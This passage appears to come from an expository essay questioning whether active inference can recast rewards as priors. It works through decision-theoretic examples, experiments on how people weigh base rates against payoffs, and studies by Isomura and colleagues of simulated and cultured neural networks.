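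Learning priors from experience works well for ordinary beliefs but is a problem for goals. Suppose an animal gives a wet mouth a preferred probability of 0.9, and holds this as firmly as if its mouth had been wet on 9 days out of 10. A drought follows, and its mouth is wet on only 10 of the next 90 days. If the animal learned preferences the way it learns frequencies, the probability would fall to 19/100, or 0.19. It would come to expect thirst and stop looking for water. The argument that priors are learnable therefore doesn't apply to goals, which an agent has to hold too firmly for evidence to shift.

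Researchers can also use model evidence to compare their own models of a person. Suppose one model gives tea a probability of 0.9 each morning, and another treats every probability of tea as equally likely. If the person has tea on nine mornings out of ten, the evidence for the first model is 4.3 times as high. If she has tea on only five, the evidence for the second is 61 times as high. An explanation in terms of priors can therefore fail, as long as researchers choose the prior before seeing the data. But a model in which tea has a utility 2.2 higher than coffee, and choices follow the standard softmax rule, also gives tea a probability of 0.9. Researchers can use the comparison to favor a definite model over a vague one, but not to distinguish a prior from a utility when both predict the same choices.

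### How much danger is a meal worth?

The philosopher David Spurrett makes a more practical complaint in *What is to be done?* (2012). He points out that an animal that expects to forage still has to decide where and how to forage, and how to balance foraging against other things it expects to do, such as avoiding predators and reproducing.

A preference distribution does settle such trade-offs, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose an animal assigns a preferred probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.99 to being unhurt, and treats the two as independent. If it maximises expected log preference, it will accept a risk of injury of up to 48% for a certain meal, even though these probabilities sound cautious. In log preference, being fed is worth ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 more than being hungry, and being unhurt is worth ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 more than being hurt, so the break-even risk is 2.20/4.60 =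 0.48.

For the animal to refuse any risk of injury above 1%, the natural log of its preferred probability would have to be about 220 lower for being hurt than for being unhurt, which means a preferred probability of injury of about 1 in 10⁹⁵. One would get that number by deciding how much danger a meal is worth, which is the information a reward function contains, and not by asking how often the animal expects to be injured.

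### What happens when only the payoffs change?

Take the umbrella owner who gives rain a probability of 20% and should follow the forecast. Suppose she buys an expensive suit, which raises her loss from getting wet from 4 to 24, while carrying an umbrella in dry weather still has a loss of 1. She should now carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 4%. The chance is about 6% even after a forecast of dry weather, so she should always carry one. We can work this out in advance because her beliefs and losses are separate and only the loss has changed.

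Moving her original losses into her prior raised her probability of rain to 50%. After she buys the suit, that probability would have to be 86%. Wald's theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists, but it doesn't explain why buying a suit should make rain seem more likely. We can find the new prior only by working out what the new loss implies.

Proponents can reasonably answer that the suit changes her preference distribution over outcomes, not her prior over the weather. But this answer keeps beliefs and preferences separate, and the theorem doesn't support it.

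### Do people treat base rates and payoffs alike?

Psychologists have studied a version of this question by asking people to sort ambiguous items into two categories, A and B. Let V be the payment for a correct answer in each category, with nothing for a mistake. To earn the most money on average, a person should answer B when

$$\frac{P(x \mid B)}{P(x \mid A)} > k, \qquad k = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{V_A}{V_B}$$

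The left-hand side measures how strongly the item *x* points to B. The threshold *k* depends on the base rates (how common each category is) and the payoffs only through their product. Making A three times as common as B gives a threshold of 3, and so does making the payoff for A three times the payoff for B.

In a 1981 study, Healy and Kubovy showed people numbers that stood for heights and asked whether each was the height of a man or a woman. People moved their thresholds in the right direction when the base rates or payoffs changed, but not far enough. They came closer to the best threshold when the base rates changed than when the payoffs did, even though the best threshold was the same in both cases.

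In a later experiment, eight people learned to sort dots into two overlapping categories, A and B, by their position on a screen. Each session had 480 trials with feedback, followed by 120 without it. In one condition, A was three times as common as B, and every correct answer earned 2 cents. In another, the categories were equally common, but a correct A earned 3 cents and a correct B earned 1 cent.

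These two conditions pay the same at every threshold. In 120 trials, the first has 90 As worth 2 cents each and the second has 60 worth 3 cents each, so the As total $1.80 in both. The Bs total 60 cents in both. At the greater overlap, the best strategy earns about $1.87 in either condition. People who cared only about money would have no reason to treat the two conditions differently.

As in the earlier study, people's thresholds were closer to the best value when the base rates were unequal than when the payoffs were. One explanation is that people want to be right as well as to earn money. When A is more common, the strategy that earns the most is also the most accurate, and is right 78% of the time. When A and B are equally common but A pays more, the strategy that earns the most is right just 61% of the time, because it labels most Bs as A. Ignoring the payoffs would raise accuracy to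 69%. People in this condition were more accurate than the strategy that earns the most, which fits this explanation.

For example, suppose being right is worth an extra cent to someone. With unequal payoffs, her threshold should be (3 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 2, instead of 3. With unequal base rates, it should still be 3, because the extra cent is the same for both categories. A threshold of 2 in the payoff condition would make her right about 65% of the time and reduce her earnings by only about 2 cents over 120 trials.

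This can't be the whole explanation, because people's thresholds were also too low when only the base rates were unequal. People may have stopped adjusting their thresholds once there was little left to gain. When the categories overlapped less, a poor threshold led to larger losses, and people's thresholds were closer to the best ones.

### What could proponents say about these results?

A preference distribution could encode the wish to be right by giving correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones that earn the same money. This would fit the data as well as a reward for being right does. The experiments count against the assumption that people want only money, whether it is written as a reward function or as a preference distribution.

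It would be harder to explain the results with a prior over categories. If someone's threshold is 2 when the payoffs are 3 and 1, her choices are optimal for a person who wants only money and believes that 40% of the dots are As. But half of the dots were As, and when the payoffs were equal, people's average thresholds were close to 1, which is optimal for someone who believes that half are As. A prior could explain her threshold only if her belief fell from 50% to 40% because As had become more valuable. Wald's theorem allows this prior, but it isn't a believable account of what she thinks.

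The experimenters also tested whether people combine base rates and payoffs as the formula requires. If both favour A by three to one, the best threshold is 9. On a log scale the two effects should add up, and the experimenters found no significant departure from this, although with eight people they could have missed a small one. Someone who multiplied beliefs and payoffs together in advance and remembered only the product would show the same pattern, so this result doesn't tell us whether people store the two separately. Sohn and Jazayeri's experiment with equivalent pairs of priors and costs was a better test because it looked at what people do while adjusting from one pair to the other.

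Another approach tests whether payoffs change what people see. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* compares a task in which people categorise lines by length with one in which they reproduce the length. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, affected responses in both. Base rates and payoffs affected categorisation more than the illusion did, but the analysis favoured a model in which they had no effect on reproduction. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* found that the illusion affected people's confidence more than their decisions (a standardised difference of 0.42), while base rates and payoffs affected their decisions more than their confidence (0.41 and 0.62).

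If people stored payoffs in the beliefs they use for perception, a better-paid length should have changed how long the lines looked. The reproductions suggest that it didn't. But base rates didn't change how the lines looked either, although a perceptual prior should contain them. Payoffs and base rates therefore both seem to act on the response. Proponents could represent both as a prior over actions, like a habit of answering "long". That would fit the results, but Wald's theorem doesn't provide that kind of prior.

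### Does the same behaviour imply the same mechanism?

Someone who follows forecasts out of habit can behave optimally under a prior that she doesn't hold. Similarly, an animal can choose as if it had a certain prior without its brain doing anything like Bayesian inference.

The theorem also leaves the form of the generative model open, so Isomura and colleagues used a separate calculation for one class of two-layer networks of neurons. The middle layer receives the observations and connects back to itself, and the output layer determines the actions.

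They start with an equation for how each neuron's activity changes in response to its inputs, and integrate it to find a cost function that the activity reduces. They then assume that changes in the connections between neurons reduce the same function. This gives a learning rule in which connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together, with a correction that keeps the connections stable. Finally, they compare the cost function term by term with the variational free energy of a generative model in which each hidden state is either on or off. The two match, apart from a remainder that becomes negligible over time.

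A single neuron shows how the match works. Let its activity be

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(I + \varphi)}}$$

where *I* is the total input and φ is a constant that sets how easily the neuron fires. Bayes' rule has the same form if *x* is the probability that a hidden source is on, *I* is the log of how much more probable the observation is when the source is on, and φ is the log of the prior odds. Suppose the observation is four times as probable when the source is on, so *I* is ln 4. If φ is 0, the prior probability is 0.5 and the neuron's activity is 0.8. If φ is −ln 4, the prior probability is 0.2 and the activity is 0.5. A neuron that fires less readily is thus equivalent to one with a lower prior.

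In the full network, activity corresponds to beliefs about hidden states, connection strengths to beliefs about how those states cause observations, and firing thresholds to priors. These correspondences are much more specific than the theorem, because they imply that changing a particular property of the neurons should have the same effect as changing a particular prior.

### Can a network's priors explain what it does?

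Isomura and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze. The network's input was the cells around it, and it had 20,000 steps to get from the left side to the right edge. At each decision it chose one of 256 sequences of four moves, a quarter of which began with a step to the right. After a delay, a signal strengthened the connections behind its recent decisions if it had moved right, and weakened them if it hadn't.

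The researchers changed the output neurons' thresholds so that the total prior probability of starting with a step to the right was about 15%, 25% or 35%. The network with the 35% prior did better at first, but later it kept selecting steps to the right even near a wall. The researchers could also estimate these priors from the network's activity and use them to predict how it would learn in new mazes.

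This is a better kind of explanation than finding a prior afterwards, because here the priors came before the behaviour. But the data came from the same kind of network that the researchers used to analyse them, so the conditions favoured the method. Reward also remains in the simulation. The delayed signal encodes what Isomura and colleagues call risk, which is low when the network moves to the right. They say that the network's preferences are implicit in this risk function, which they chose themselves. Calling the function part of a generative model doesn't explain why the network should prefer to go right.

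### Predicting how living neurons learn

The next step was to use real neurons. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, had already compared the responses of cultured neurons with those of a simulated ideal Bayesian observer. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tried to predict how such neurons would change. They acknowledge the criticism that the free-energy principle can describe any biological data and argue that one can still ask whether it predicts data in advance.

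Researchers grew cortical neurons from rat embryos in a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated them with patterns of 32 inputs. Two hidden sources, each on or off at random, produced the patterns. Half of the inputs copied the first source with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25, and these probabilities were reversed for the other half. The task resembles separating two mixed voices. With repeated stimulation, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other.

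From the neurons' responses at the start of training, the researchers estimated the network's cost function and its priors. They used these estimates to predict how the connection strengths would change and how the neurons would respond after training, and they report that the predictions were successful. They also used drugs to make the neurons more or less excitable. Both changes disrupted the neurons' ability to separate the sources, as expected if firing thresholds encode priors. A 2025 review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, describes this work as the most direct evidence so far that cultured networks perform variational Bayesian inference.

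The predictions could have been wrong, because the neurons might have changed their connections by a rule unrelated to the cost function estimated from their activity. The result therefore supports the assumption that activity and learning reduce a common cost, at least in these cultures.

This result is weaker evidence that the neurons are doing Bayesian inference in any further sense. The neural cost function and the variational free energy are the same function in two notations, so someone who used only the neural cost function, and never mentioned beliefs, would have made the same predictions. Proponents can answer that the Bayesian notation makes it clear that the activity represents the two hidden sources, which makes it easier to see what the network is learning.

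The experiment also doesn't test whether rewards can be priors. The neurons didn't choose anything, their responses didn't affect later stimuli, and no outcome was better for them than another, so there was nothing for a preference distribution to describe. The priors were beliefs about how often each source was on, which are priors in Wald's sense. Gershman notes that without actions, the free-energy principle makes the same predictions as the general hypothesis that the brain is Bayesian, unless one restricts the form its beliefs can take.

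### Poor choices as optimal choices with unusual priors

Proponents have also applied the idea in psychiatry and neuropsychology. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2015), writing on addiction, and Parr, Rees and Friston (2018) describe harmful or mistaken behaviour as what an optimal agent would do if it had unusual priors. This has some appeal because it treats patients' behaviour as reasonable given their beliefs, and draws attention to those beliefs as well as to what patients do wrong.

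The relabelling objection matters more here, because attributing behaviour to a belief rather than a preference could affect treatment. Suppose two people get out of bed every night to check that the front door is locked. For both, checking has a loss of 1. The first thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the door is unlocked, and assigns a loss of 10 to leaving it unlocked. The second thinks the chance is only 1 in 500, but assigns a loss of 1,000. Not checking has an expected loss of 2 for each, so both get up. From this behaviour alone, we could describe either person as having an unusual prior.

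The two people would react differently to new evidence. Suppose the first person's belief rests on 5 past evenings and the second's on 500, with the door unlocked once in each case. Both then find it locked on 30 evenings in a row. The first person's estimate falls to 1 in 35 and her expected loss from not checking falls to 0.29, so she can stay in bed. The second person's estimate hardly changes, and her expected loss falls only to 1.89. More evidence about the door helps the first person, but the second needs to become less afraid of what might happen if it is unlocked.

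A simulation that reproduces a patient's choices with an unusual prior shows that the prior is a possible explanation, but Wald's theorem already implies that some prior will fit any admissible choices. To support the explanation, researchers would have to estimate the prior from one task and use it to predict the patient's choices in another with different evidence or stakes. That prediction could fail, and a model with an ordinary prior and unusual losses might do better. Isomura and colleagues could attribute the network's poor performance in the maze to its priors because they had set those priors themselves. Researchers don't set a patient's priors, so they need an independent way to measure them.

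### Where do the priors come from?

Critics also complain that active inference doesn't explain where an agent's priors come from. Friston and colleagues try to derive the general form of these priors from the fact that living things keep themselves within a narrow range of states, and argue that an organism should therefore expect to act in ways that reduce its uncertainty about the world. Isomura and colleagues add that a network's firing thresholds could adjust slowly to reduce the same loss function that its activity reduces, so that its priors would come to fit its surroundings. These are serious proposals about curiosity and ordinary beliefs, but they don't determine particular goals. A desert mouse and a sea fish both survive by keeping the salt in their blood within narrow limits, but the general argument doesn't specify those limits or how much danger either animal will accept to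 stay within them. Biologists have to find that out by studying the animals, and they would have to do the same if they described the animals' goals as rewards.
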